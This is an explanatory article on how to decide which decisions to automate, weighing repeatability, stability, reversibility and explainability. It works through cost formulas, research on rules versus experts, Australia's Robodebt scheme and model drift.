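# Which decisions to automate and which to leave to people: repeatability, stability, reversibility and explainability as criteria

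## What it means to automate a decision, and where the criteria come from

Decision automation is the use of a machine, nowadays nearly always a computer program, to make a choice that a person would otherwise make. Banks use it to approve card payments, insurers to set premiums, and software companies to let AI systems change files on their own. Not every decision suits a machine. Managers, regulators and AI developers sort the ones that do from the ones that don't with short lists of criteria, and four criteria turn up most often:

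- Repeatability is the extent to which a decision recurs in cases similar enough for results in some to inform the others.
- Stability is the extent to which the relation between the facts of a case and the right decision stays the same over time.
- Reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo the effects of a decision, at what cost and how soon.
- Explainability is whether someone can say afterwards, truthfully and usefully, why a decision came out as it did.

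Four decisions will serve as examples, because the criteria treat them so differently:

- An online shop approves a 40-euro refund for a customer whose parcel never arrived.
- A bank refuses a consumer loan.
- An AI agent, meaning an AI system that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or changing files, deletes a company's database while clearing space on a server.
- A health authority closes a hospital ward.

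### Predictions and decisions, policies and cases

A decision is a choice among options that commits someone to an action, whereas a prediction only informs that choice. The two are easy to confuse because much of what people call automated decision-making is automated prediction with a rule added.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, pull them apart with the standard mathematics of choice under uncertainty. Someone must pick an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. Each pairing of action and state has a payoff, u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal s that sharpens the probabilities of the various states into a distribution F(θ | s), and the best action is the x that maximises the expected payoff:

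∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

The prediction supplies F but not u, so somebody has to work out what each outcome is worth. Agrawal and colleagues call this work judgment.

Their example is card fraud. A bank has to weigh the cost of refusing an honest customer against the cost of letting a thief through only when it is unsure whether a payment is fraudulent. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model estimates a 5 percent chance that a 200-euro payment is fraudulent. Approving it carries an expected loss of 10 euros. If turning away an honest customer costs the bank 5 euros in annoyance and lost business, refusing carries an expected loss of 4.75 euros, so the bank should refuse. If it costs 20 euros, the same prediction gives an expected loss of 19 euros for refusing, so the bank should approve.

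Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do this valuing. That assumption is a little dated, since a current language model can produce a plausible estimate of what a wrongly refused payment costs, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. However good a scan is, a one-in-three chance that a liver mass is malignant doesn't settle whether to operate until someone or something has put a value on operating needlessly and on missing a cancer.

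Engineers make the same distinction. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) list four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. According to the textbook chapter *Automation* by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), selecting a decision differs from analysis because a system that decides must contain assumptions, stated or not, about costs and values. For example, calculating a credit score is analysis, but the cut-off below which the bank refuses credit reflects such assumptions, even though it is often only a number someone entered on a settings page.

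That cut-off is also a policy, meaning a general rule or model that decides many individual cases. When a bank automates loan refusals, people choose the rule instead of deciding each case. Agrawal and colleagues likewise describe automation as encoding judgment in the machine in advance, which works where someone already knows the best action for each situation that might arise.

They draw a slightly odd conclusion from this, which they offer as speculation. Machines can handle both the most common situations, because people have met them often enough to know what to do, and the rarest, because nobody knows what to do and a fixed default will serve as well as anything. People should handle the situations in between, which are rare enough that nobody has written a rule but predictable enough that thinking about them helps. This result depends on the model always having a safe action available,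 with the same payoff whatever happens. A shop facing a bizarre refund claim has something like that, since it can pay the 40 euros and move on. A health authority deciding whether to close a ward has no such option, because keeping the ward open can be as harmful as closing it.

The distinction between policy and case also matters because the criteria may well give a different answer for a rule than for the cases under it. Automating a small, frequent decision creates a larger, infrequent one about which rule to adopt. A refund rule that wrongly rejects one claim in fifty does little harm in any single case, but over a hundred thousand claims it turns away two thousand customers.

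### Degrees of automation

Between a person deciding alone and a machine deciding alone there are several arrangements, and the degree of automation is how much of the decision the machine makes. Five rungs cover most of what organisations actually do. In the refund example they look like this:

1. Advice: the machine estimates whether the claim is honest, and a clerk decides.
2. Human approval: the machine proposes a refund and pays it only if a clerk agrees.
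3. Human veto: the machine pays after, say, an hour unless a clerk stops it.
4. Human handling of exceptions: the machine settles ordinary claims alone and passes the unusual ones to a clerk.
5. No review: the machine settles every claim and nobody examines the results.

Engineers use a finer scale, the ten-level framework of Parasuraman and colleagues, which Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it gives advice, which narrows from a complete set of options to a single suggestion. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It informs the person always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when it "decides to do so" at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. A cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground is at level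 4, because the pilot can ignore it. One that takes the controls if the pilot fails to act is between levels 5 and 8, depending on how much time and information the pilot gets.

Exception handling has no level of its own on that scale, because the ten levels describe how a person and a machine share one decision, whereas exception handling divides a stream of decisions between them. It is probably the most common arrangement in business. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this same arrangement, with the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. An operator who rarely runs the plant loses the skill to run it, and then has to step in when it is running abnormally.

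Veto has a similar weakness, which psychologists knew about much earlier. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report by ten psychologists for American aviation planners, concluded that people make poor monitors. In long stretches of inactivity they get bored and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who hasn't followed the traffic in the minutes before an emergency also can't take over sensibly. The psychologists proposed that machines monitor people instead. A controller would direct the aircraft, and equipment would prevent the controller from assigning two of them to the same block of space. So a rung with a person on it is safer than the rung above only if the person can do the job that the rung leaves them.

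### Where the criteria come from

The 1951 report is also the usual starting point for the history of the criteria. Its authors wanted a general answer to the question of what people should do and what machines should do, and they looked for it by comparing abilities. People, they found, surpassed the machines of the day in six respects:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
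- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines surpassed people in five:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- performing "repetitive, routine tasks"
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many things at once

Fitts already uses early forms of two of today's criteria, repeatability and stability. He considers machines better at repetitive tasks because they make fewer errors in routine work, respond faster and more uniformly, and don't get bored. He touches on stability when he says that human flexibility matters most in a changing system, such as one where new techniques keep coming into use.

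The list had an obvious weakness as a guide to allocation, which its authors acknowledged: nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Machines now recognise faces, recall relevant facts from enormous stores of text and find general principles in data, so they can do a good part of what the list assigned to people. Any list that compares the abilities of people and machines will go out of date in this way. How often a decision comes up and whether anyone can undo it depend much less on how good the machine is. That is a fair reason to base criteria on the decision instead of on who or what makes it, though it works less well for explainability, which depends on both.

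In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Herbert Simon (1960) distinguished programmed decisions, which are routine and well defined enough for an organisation to have a set procedure, from nonprogrammed ones, which are novel, ill-structured and consequential. Large companies programmed their payroll before they had computers, by writing down the steps and giving each one to a particular clerk. So a decision can move from one class to the other as people learn how to handle it.

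The distinction between routine and novel decisions conflates several properties. Novel decisions are often consequential and routine ones often aren't, but the loan refusal can be both routine and consequential. It is the bank's four-hundredth that week, yet it may decide whether the applicant can take a job that needs a car. A manager who asks only whether the decision is routine will automate it without noticing how much it may matter to the applicant.

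In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) compare human and AI decision-making on five factors: how specific the search space is, how interpretable the process and its outcome are, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision must be made, and how replicable it is. From this they derive three ways of combining the two. An organisation can delegate fully to the AI, have people and AI decide in sequence (in either order), or aggregate their separate decisions into one.

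Interpretability is close to what explainability means here, but replicability differs from repeatability despite the similar name. Replicability concerns whether whoever decides would give the same answer to the same case a second time, while repeatability concerns whether similar cases come up at all. A computer could give a perfectly replicable answer about closing the ward, and the decision would still be a one-off.

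None of the five factors covers whether anyone can undo a mistake. That concern entered the criteria mostly through cost, and reversibility is one of the main things that determine cost. The framework of Parasuraman and colleagues includes the cost of outcomes among its secondary tests, after the effects on the human operator. Vasant Dhar's map of decisions gives cost the same rank as predictability, with cost per error on one axis and predictability on the other.

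### The expected-cost comparison

Weighing harms against benefits can also put the criteria on a common scale. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, worked out an early version of this for one narrow task, detecting failures. Their method calculates the expected value of relying on the person and of relying on the machine, and picks the higher. The calculation uses each one's probability of missing a failure or raising a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the harms and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

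A simpler and more general form will do for most purposes. The cost per decision is

- for a machine: e_m·L_m + c_m + F/N
- for a person: e_h·L_h + c_h

Here e is the error rate, L is the cost of error (the loss from one wrong decision, including losses to other people), and c is the running cost of one decision. F is the fixed yearly cost of building and maintaining the machine, and N is the number of decisions a year.

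Take the refund, again with invented figures. A clerk gets 3 percent of claims wrong at 40 euros a time and costs 4 euros in wages per claim, which makes 5.20 euros. The machine is worse at the job and gets 5 percent wrong, but costs only 10 cents to run, which makes 2.10 euros before fixed costs. If those are 31,000 euros a year, the machine becomes the cheaper option once

N > F / (e_h·L_h + c_h − e_m·L_m − c_m) = 31,000 / 3.10 = 10,000 claims a year.

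A shop with 100,000 claims pays 2.41 euros for each by machine, and one with 1,000 claims pays 33.10. The less accurate decider wins in the big shop, which is the right result when errors are this cheap. (If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, no volume of claims will rescue the machine.)

Each criterion affects particular terms. Repeatability determines N and whether anyone can know the error rate e_m, because measuring it takes many similar cases with known outcomes. For the hospital ward, N is perhaps one in several years, so nobody could estimate e_m reliably. Stability affects how e_m changes over time. A rate that a bank measured in January may be wrong by December, and each round of retraining adds to F.

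Reversibility affects L, and its effect can outweigh every other factor. Suppose an agent that tidies servers wrongly deletes a database once in 10,000 jobs. If the loss is 2 million euros, the expected loss is 200 euros a job. Paying a person 5 euros to check each job is then worthwhile even if they catch only half the mistakes, because the check saves an average of 100 euros. With a tested backup, the loss might fall to 5,000 euros and the expected loss to 50 cents a job, so the same 5-euro check would save only 25 cents.

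Explainability fits the formula least well, because the formula doesn't capture much of its importance. It can still lower e, since a bank that can see why its model refused someone may spot a mistyped income. It can also lower L if the applicant gets the mistake corrected quickly.

L_m and L_h have separate symbols because a machine's errors can spread further than a person's. A clerk who misreads a rule affects only that clerk's cases until a colleague notices, while a machine with the same error applies it everywhere at once, so losses can build up before anyone reacts. A single error rate also combines the two kinds of error that Sheridan and Parasuraman distinguish. Paying a dishonest claim costs the shop 40 euros, but refusing an honest one may drive a customer away. Two deciders who are both wrong 5 percent of the time can therefore cause quite different losses.

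The formula also compares only fully human decisions with fully automated ones. Human approval adds the cost of the reviewer's time to the machine's running cost, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer lowers the error rate enough. With exception handling, people decide only the hard cases, and their error rate on those is likely to be higher than a clerk's average.

The formula leaves out who bears the loss and what the decider owes the person affected. L adds up everybody's losses, assuming the bank counts any besides its own, so it is the same whether a thousand people lose 10 euros each or one person loses 10,000. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower misses out on some interest, but the borrower may lose the job. If the bank's model never made a mistake, e_m would be zero and the loss term would vanish, but an applicant it turned down could still reasonably ask for the reason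 and for someone to hear their side.

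## Repeatability: how often the same decision comes up

Repeatability is often the first test practitioners apply. The management consultancy Oliver Wyman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2016), proposed automating decisions that companies make "thousands of times over with the same type of data", such as prices and loans. An IBM marketing manager, in *When Should You Automate a Business Decision?*, recommended automating "frequently occurring, highly variable decisions". The two recommendations are compatible, because IBM's examples also include prices and eligibility checks, where the answer varies from customer to customer but the question and the kind of data stay the same.

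Both pieces treat three properties as one: whether there are many decisions, whether the cases are alike, and whether anyone finds out which decisions were wrong. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

- Volume: an asylum office decides tens of thousands of claims a year. Each depends on one person's story, and if the office wrongly sends someone back, it will usually never hear what happened to them.
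- Similarity: a village foundation awards one scholarship a year, using the same form and the same rules each time. It never learns how the applicants it turned down would have done with the money.
- Feedback: a salvage crew trying to free a ship wedged across a canal knows within days whether its plan worked. It may never see another ship stuck in the same way.

The asylum office would soon recover the cost of a machine but couldn't tell whether it made good decisions. The foundation could write its rule on one page, but software to apply it would be a waste of money. The salvage crew gets a clear result from each job but learns little from it about the next one.

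Most decisions have some of each property. The online shop's refunds are numerous and alike, but the feedback is lopsided, because an honest customer who is refused will probably complain, while a dishonest one who gets 40 euros keeps quiet. The bank finds out which borrowers failed to repay, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. A model that rejects too many people from some group can therefore keep doing so for years without the bank's loss figures showing it. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the people the model would reject, and accept the losses, to find out how many repay.

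How repeatable a decision is also depends on how broadly someone describes it. A bank might make 20,000 consumer loan decisions a year, but only 60 about people in their first year of self-employment. For a newly self-employed applicant, those 60 are the most relevant but too few, and much of the data from the full 20,000 is about people quite unlike the applicant. There is no neutral way to choose between the broad class and the narrow one, and a manager who already wants to automate has a reason to prefer the broad one, since it makes the decision look more repeatable.

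### Volume and the break-even point

As the refund example showed, a machine pays for itself only above a certain volume. A second set of invented figures shows what that volume depends on. Suppose a machine costs 200,000 euros a year to build and maintain, plus 5 cents per decision, and gets 3 percent of cases wrong. A person costs 5 euros per decision and gets 4 percent wrong. Each mistake costs 50 euros.

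The person costs 5 + 0.04 × 50 = 7 euros per decision at any volume. The machine costs 0.05 + 0.03 × 50 = 1.55 euros, plus its share of the fixed cost:

| Decisions a year | Machine, euros per decision | Person, euros per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 201.55 | 7.00 |
| 10,000 | 21.55 | 7.00 |
| 36,700 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.55 | 7.00 |

The break-even point is 200,000 / (7 − 1.55), or just under 36,700 decisions a year. If the machine never made a mistake, that would fall only to about 28,800, whereas halving the fixed cost would bring it down to about 18,300.

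Only the cases the machine settles alone count toward break-even, and most systems pass some to a person. The IBM article reports that BeneCard fully automated over 80 percent of its claims, though this is a vendor's figure about its own customer. If a fifth of cases go to staff at the usual 7 euros, the company in the example needs about 45,900 cases a year to break even. Oliver Wyman points out that a firm with too many exceptions ends up processing cases by hand again.

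### Repetition as a way of measuring error

The calculation above assumed that the machine's error rate was 3 percent. The number of checked cases needed to establish such a rate can be calculated.

Suppose a machine has decided n cases and a thorough check has found no mistakes. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

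(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. After 300 cases without an error, the error rate is probably below about 1 percent. Collecting 300 cases would take 75 years for a decision that comes up four times a year.

Showing that the machine is better than a person takes far more cases than showing that it is good enough, if the two perform about equally well. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 3 percent and a 4 percent error rate, at the usual level of statistical significance, the company needs roughly 5,300 cases from the machine and another 5,300 from its staff. With 100,000 decisions a year, it could collect them in under six weeks, but with 1,000 it would need more than ten years.

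The rate of rare disasters is even harder to measure. If an AI agent that tidies servers wrongly deletes a database once in 10,000 jobs, we would need 30,000 jobs without a wrongful deletion to show that a new version does better. If an agent works perfectly for a month at 50 jobs a day, we can conclude only that its disaster rate is probably below one in 500.

The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones and that errors are independent. A test record with no errors can be worthless if the cases change over time or if the test set left out the difficult ones.

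When a decision is rare, people's error rate is as hard to measure as a machine's, so rarity alone is not a reason to leave the decision to people. A health authority that closes a ward once every few years has too few cases to measure how well its directors make that decision. They may have a track record in related decisions, and they can be asked to give reasons, but their error rate on ward closures remains unknown.

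### Rules against experts

Where decisions do recur, researchers have compared people with simple rules for some seventy years, and the people have done badly. The psychologist Paul Meehl started the argument in 1954 with a book that reviewed about 20 studies, most of which compared clinical psychologists with statistical formulas. The outcomes being predicted ranged from academic success to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the formulas predicted better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

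One reason is that people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge, from the personality tests of 861 patients with known diagnoses, whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, to capture how much weight the clinician gave to each of 11 test scales, and compared the formula with the clinician on new cases. The formula almost always did better, because it applied the clinician's weights the same way every time.

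Robyn Dawes took this further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which showed that the weights didn't have to be right. In Dawes's examples, a formula that put the relevant factors on a common scale and added them up with equal weights predicted better than the experts did. Even random weights did at least as well as the experts on average, provided each factor counted in the right direction. The experts were useful for identifying the relevant factors and the direction in which each one counted, but they were bad at adding them up.

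The largest of these comparisons, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It compared people's judgment with formulas and other fixed procedures as ways of combining data. The fixed procedures were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), an earlier count of 136 studies, found 64 that favoured the formula, 64 that were roughly a tie and 8 that favoured the clinician.

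The usual claim that rules beat experts is a bit too strong, because the two tied in about half the studies. In those cases, the argument for a rule is that it costs less. The studies tested predictions, so they don't measure what each outcome is worth. Researchers can only make such comparisons where there are many similar cases with known outcomes, so all the evidence comes from recurring decisions. That makes it strong for those decisions, but it supports very little about closing the ward.

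### When experience produces skill

Some experts really are good. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree when they wrote their paper and mostly didn't. They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, even if the expert can't say what they are.
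2. The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since a public and reliable sign that a share will rise would already have raised its price. Firefighters fail the second when they meet a kind of fire they haven't seen before.

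Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. He saw many similar cases and got prompt feedback, and every case made him more confident. A learning algorithm trained on his ward's records would have made the same mistake. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in general. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would do well, and he stayed sure after statistics showed that his assessments were close to worthless.

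The two conditions are almost exactly those needed to train a statistical model. But people can also learn to make repeatable decisions well, and when a decision isn't repeatable, a model's answer is as much a guess as a person's. Repeatability alone therefore can't show that the machine is better. In recurring cases, the choice depends mostly on consistency and running cost. Goldberg's result suggests that consistency matters most where the cues are real but weak, because a person's day-to-day variation then obscures them.

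### The broken leg

The best-known objection to rules comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a usually accurate formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema this evening. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction. A person can take into account a rare but decisive fact that the rule leaves out.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

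Defenders of rules have a good reply, which is that people see broken-leg exceptions far too often. In Meehl's review, the clinicians had all the information the formulas had, and more. If they had been good at spotting decisive exceptions, the extra information should have made their predictions more accurate than the formulas', but it mostly didn't. Each time they reached a different conclusion from the one a formula would have reached, something had presumably looked decisive to them.

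But a fact that turns up once in a thousand cases barely affects an average accuracy score, even if missing it is a disaster. Suppose a reviewer overrides the machine in 20 cases out of 1,000. One of the 20 is a real broken leg. In the other 19 the machine was right, and each needless override costs 50 euros, or 950 euros in total. The company should stop the overrides if missing the broken leg would have cost 500 euros, but allow them if it would have cost 5,000, even though 19 out of 20 are wrong.

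An organisation can also limit overrides to the unusual facts, such as a broken leg, that anyone can verify and whose implications everyone agrees on. A loan officer could then override the model after finding an extra zero in the applicant's income, but not because of a bad feeling about the applicant. This rule would keep most of the benefit, although it would also rule out judgments like those of the neonatal nurses, who were right before they could say why.

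The amputee case is unusual because the assessor was in the room and could see that the foot was missing, but the form had no place to record it. A current language model could read a note saying that the client's leg had been amputated and work out that "no foot problems" was the wrong conclusion. So people are no longer the only ones who can notice decisive facts like a broken leg. Someone still has to make sure that such facts can be recorded, whether a clerk or a machine makes the decision.

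### General-purpose models and decisions that come up once

Language models raise a larger problem for the criterion. The fairness textbook distinguishes three ways to automate a decision, and repeatability became a popular criterion partly because two of them need many past cases. Programmers can translate a written rule into software, which needs no past cases. They can also train a model to imitate people's past judgments, which needs many examples of those judgments, or to predict outcomes, which needs many cases with known results.

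A general-purpose model has learned from a wide range of text and tasks, so it can attempt a new kind of decision from a plain-language description. This lowers the fixed cost and therefore the break-even point. If setting up such a model for a new kind of decision costs 2,000 euros a year instead of 200,000, and the other figures stay the same, the machine breaks even at about 370 decisions a year. At 1,000 decisions a year, the cost per decision falls from 201.55 euros to 3.55 euros.

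It still takes 300 error-free cases to show that a model's error rate is below 1 percent, however little the model cost to set up. Developers get around this by pooling results from different tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025), for example, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons, and models have improved a great deal since. The overall score is meaningful even if no single task recurs, because it combines results from many tasks.

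This is real evidence that models can do work for which nobody specifically trained them, and it weakens repeatability as a condition for building a system. It is less clear how well the evidence applies to a particular one-off decision. A model with a pooled score of 99 percent could be nearly perfect at contracts and spreadsheets and hopeless at ward closures. The bank had the same problem with broad and narrow classes, and it is worse here because the class is very broad. A health authority could partly address it by giving the model the files on 40 past closures elsewhere and comparing its answers with what happened. Even if the model got all 40 right, that would only show an error rate below about 7 percent, and the authority would have to make sure that the model hadn't already read about the outcomes.

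A decision that comes up once for the health authority may come up hundreds of times for the model, if other authorities ask it the same sort of question. Suppose the model tends to underestimate how far elderly patients will travel to another hospital. Each authority sees only one plausible recommendation, so nobody is in a position to notice the pattern and learn from it.

### A repeated decision repeats its error

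Automation costs less per decision when the same decision comes up often, but any error in the rule is also repeated more often. An average error rate does not show this risk. Suppose 100 clerks make 100,000 decisions, with a 3 percent chance of an error in each. If the errors are independent, about 3,000 decisions will be wrong, almost certainly between 2,800 and 3,200. If a single rule makes all the decisions instead, and there is a 3 percent chance that it is wrong for everyone, the expected number of errors is still 3,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

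Real rules are usually wrong about one type of person. People of that type get the same wrong answer every time, from every office that uses the rule. Applying a rule consistently doesn't prevent this, because a consistent rule can still be baseless. The fairness textbook gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far this can go. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. A Royal Commission, which is a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, published its findings in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times, in *Report* (2023), reprinted its overview. The calculation itself was simple. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission set out in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services:

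1. took a person's income for the whole year from tax records
2. divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights
3. compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits
4. invited the person to explain any excess
5. demanded repayment if the person failed to show that the reported figures were right.

In practice the department often averaged over the period the employer had given, but that could be the full year even for someone who had worked only part of it.

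The second step is flawed because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, goes on benefits and truthfully reports no income. The annual total is 26,000 dollars, so averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The system then treats 13,000 dollars as undeclared income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

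The department had matched welfare records against tax records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year for an officer to examine. The officer would contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to supply details. Robodebt removed most of that work and left it to the person to disprove the debt. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, and from September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of files it used to investigate in a year.

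Automating this decision because it came up so often did real damage. Manual reviews took officers' time, so they were worth doing only for files likely to show a large overpayment. Once a review cost almost nothing, every discrepancy looked worth pursuing, including the hundreds of thousands that officers had sensibly left alone. The government counted the savings, while the losses fell on people who had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

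Robodebt handled many cases, but they were alike only in the data it used. It applied the same two fields, annual income and reported income, to people with steady jobs and people who had worked for three weeks at Christmas. Its feedback was a bigger problem. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, and the system averaged the income of those who didn't, though many of them had moved house. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

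Plenty of other signals reached the government, and it acted on almost none of them:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging.
- Around the new year of 2017, the press was full of demonstrably wrong debts. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, nevertheless concluded that the system's rules reflected the law. Officials had given the Ombudsman a false account of the earlier legal advice.
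- Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging proved nothing. The department corrected those individual cases and kept the rule.
- In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was impermissible. Nobody had it finalised.

The tribunal cases are the most instructive for repeatability. The department handled each one as if it concerned only one person, when every case was feedback about the rule. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made the pattern easier to ignore.

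The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finally advised in September 2019 that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone, and in May 2020 it announced refunds. According to the Royal Commission, it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The refunds are probably part of the larger figure, because *Accountability and justice*, a submission arguing for the inquiry, put the total raised at A$1.73 billion against some 433,000 people. The Prime Minister gave a higher count of 526,000 people when the Royal Commission reported, according to the Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

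The scheme failed even to save money. The same transcript gives the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost 971 million dollars to run and wind back, and saved 406 million. This was partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The estimate doesn't include the harm to the people pursued for debts. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government raised debts against them.

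Automation was only partly to blame. The software applied the rule it was given, and officers averaging incomes by hand would have got the same wrong answers, though they would have got through far fewer cases and some would have telephoned an employer. People also worked to keep the rule in place. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman.

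Uniformity did make the errors easier to correct, because one decision could cancel all the debts the rule had produced. If officers had made hundreds of thousands of separate misjudgments, each would have needed its own review. To make such errors easier to find in future, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments that automate decisions make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

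Compensating people for the harm is taking much longer than repaying the money did. People affected by the scheme received about 112 million dollars in 2022 under an initial class-action settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants (The New Daily, 2026). The lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose to have their cases assessed individually will wait until at least the middle of 2028, thirteen years after the first pilots.

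## Stability: whether the right decision changes over time

The stability criterion is meant to catch rules that start out right and become wrong later, unlike Robodebt's averaging rule, which was wrong from its first day. Nearly every decision depends on something that changes, so the criterion's common wording, a warning against automating any decision that depends on changing variables, is ambiguous.

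Suppose a haulage firm adds a fuel surcharge to each job, calculated as the distance in kilometres times 0.3 litres per kilometre times the day's fuel price. The surcharge on a 500-kilometre job is 240 euros when fuel costs 1.60 euros a litre and 300 euros when it costs 2 euros. The price changes every day, but the formula stays right. If anything, the daily changes are a reason to automate the calculation, because a clerk may go on quoting last week's price. But if the firm buys electric lorries, the formula gives the wrong surcharge for them even when the fuel price hasn't changed.

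A changing input is harmless if the rule already takes it into account, but an automated system goes wrong when the relation between the inputs and the right decision changes.

### Two kinds of drift

Let x be the facts of a case and y the outcome that the system tries to predict, such as whether a borrower defaults. The cases that a system meets follow a joint distribution, which has two factors:

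P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

P(x) is how common each type of case is, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is for a given type. *Frouros* (2022), a paper about software for detecting drift, has a name for a change in each factor:

- Data drift is a change in P(x). For example, a bank opens a branch near a university, and many more students apply for loans.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, rents rise, and people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers default more often.

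Other researchers use the terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. It adds that a change in P(y | x) is what moves the boundary between decisions, and that P(x) and P(y | x) often change together.

Data drift can still raise a model's error rate, because most models handle some types of case better than others. Suppose a loan model misjudges 1 percent of employees and 10 percent of the self-employed. If the self-employed go from 5 to 30 percent of applicants, the overall error rate rises from 1.45 to 3.7 percent, although neither the model nor the behaviour of either group has changed.

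The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in American hospitals within weeks. Many hospitals used a model from the medical-record software company Epic Systems that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. This was partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer but sicker patients. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43 percent, even though there were 35 percent fewer patients. The study didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate. Even accurate alerts may have prompted the wrong response, because hospitals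 had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

The right decision can also change when neither factor does, because it depends on payoffs as well as predictions. In the card fraud example, a higher cost of turning away an honest customer alone changed the right decision from refusing to approving. A rival that makes it easier to switch banks could raise that cost while the fraud risk stays the same. Comparing old payment data with new wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to review the payoffs separately.

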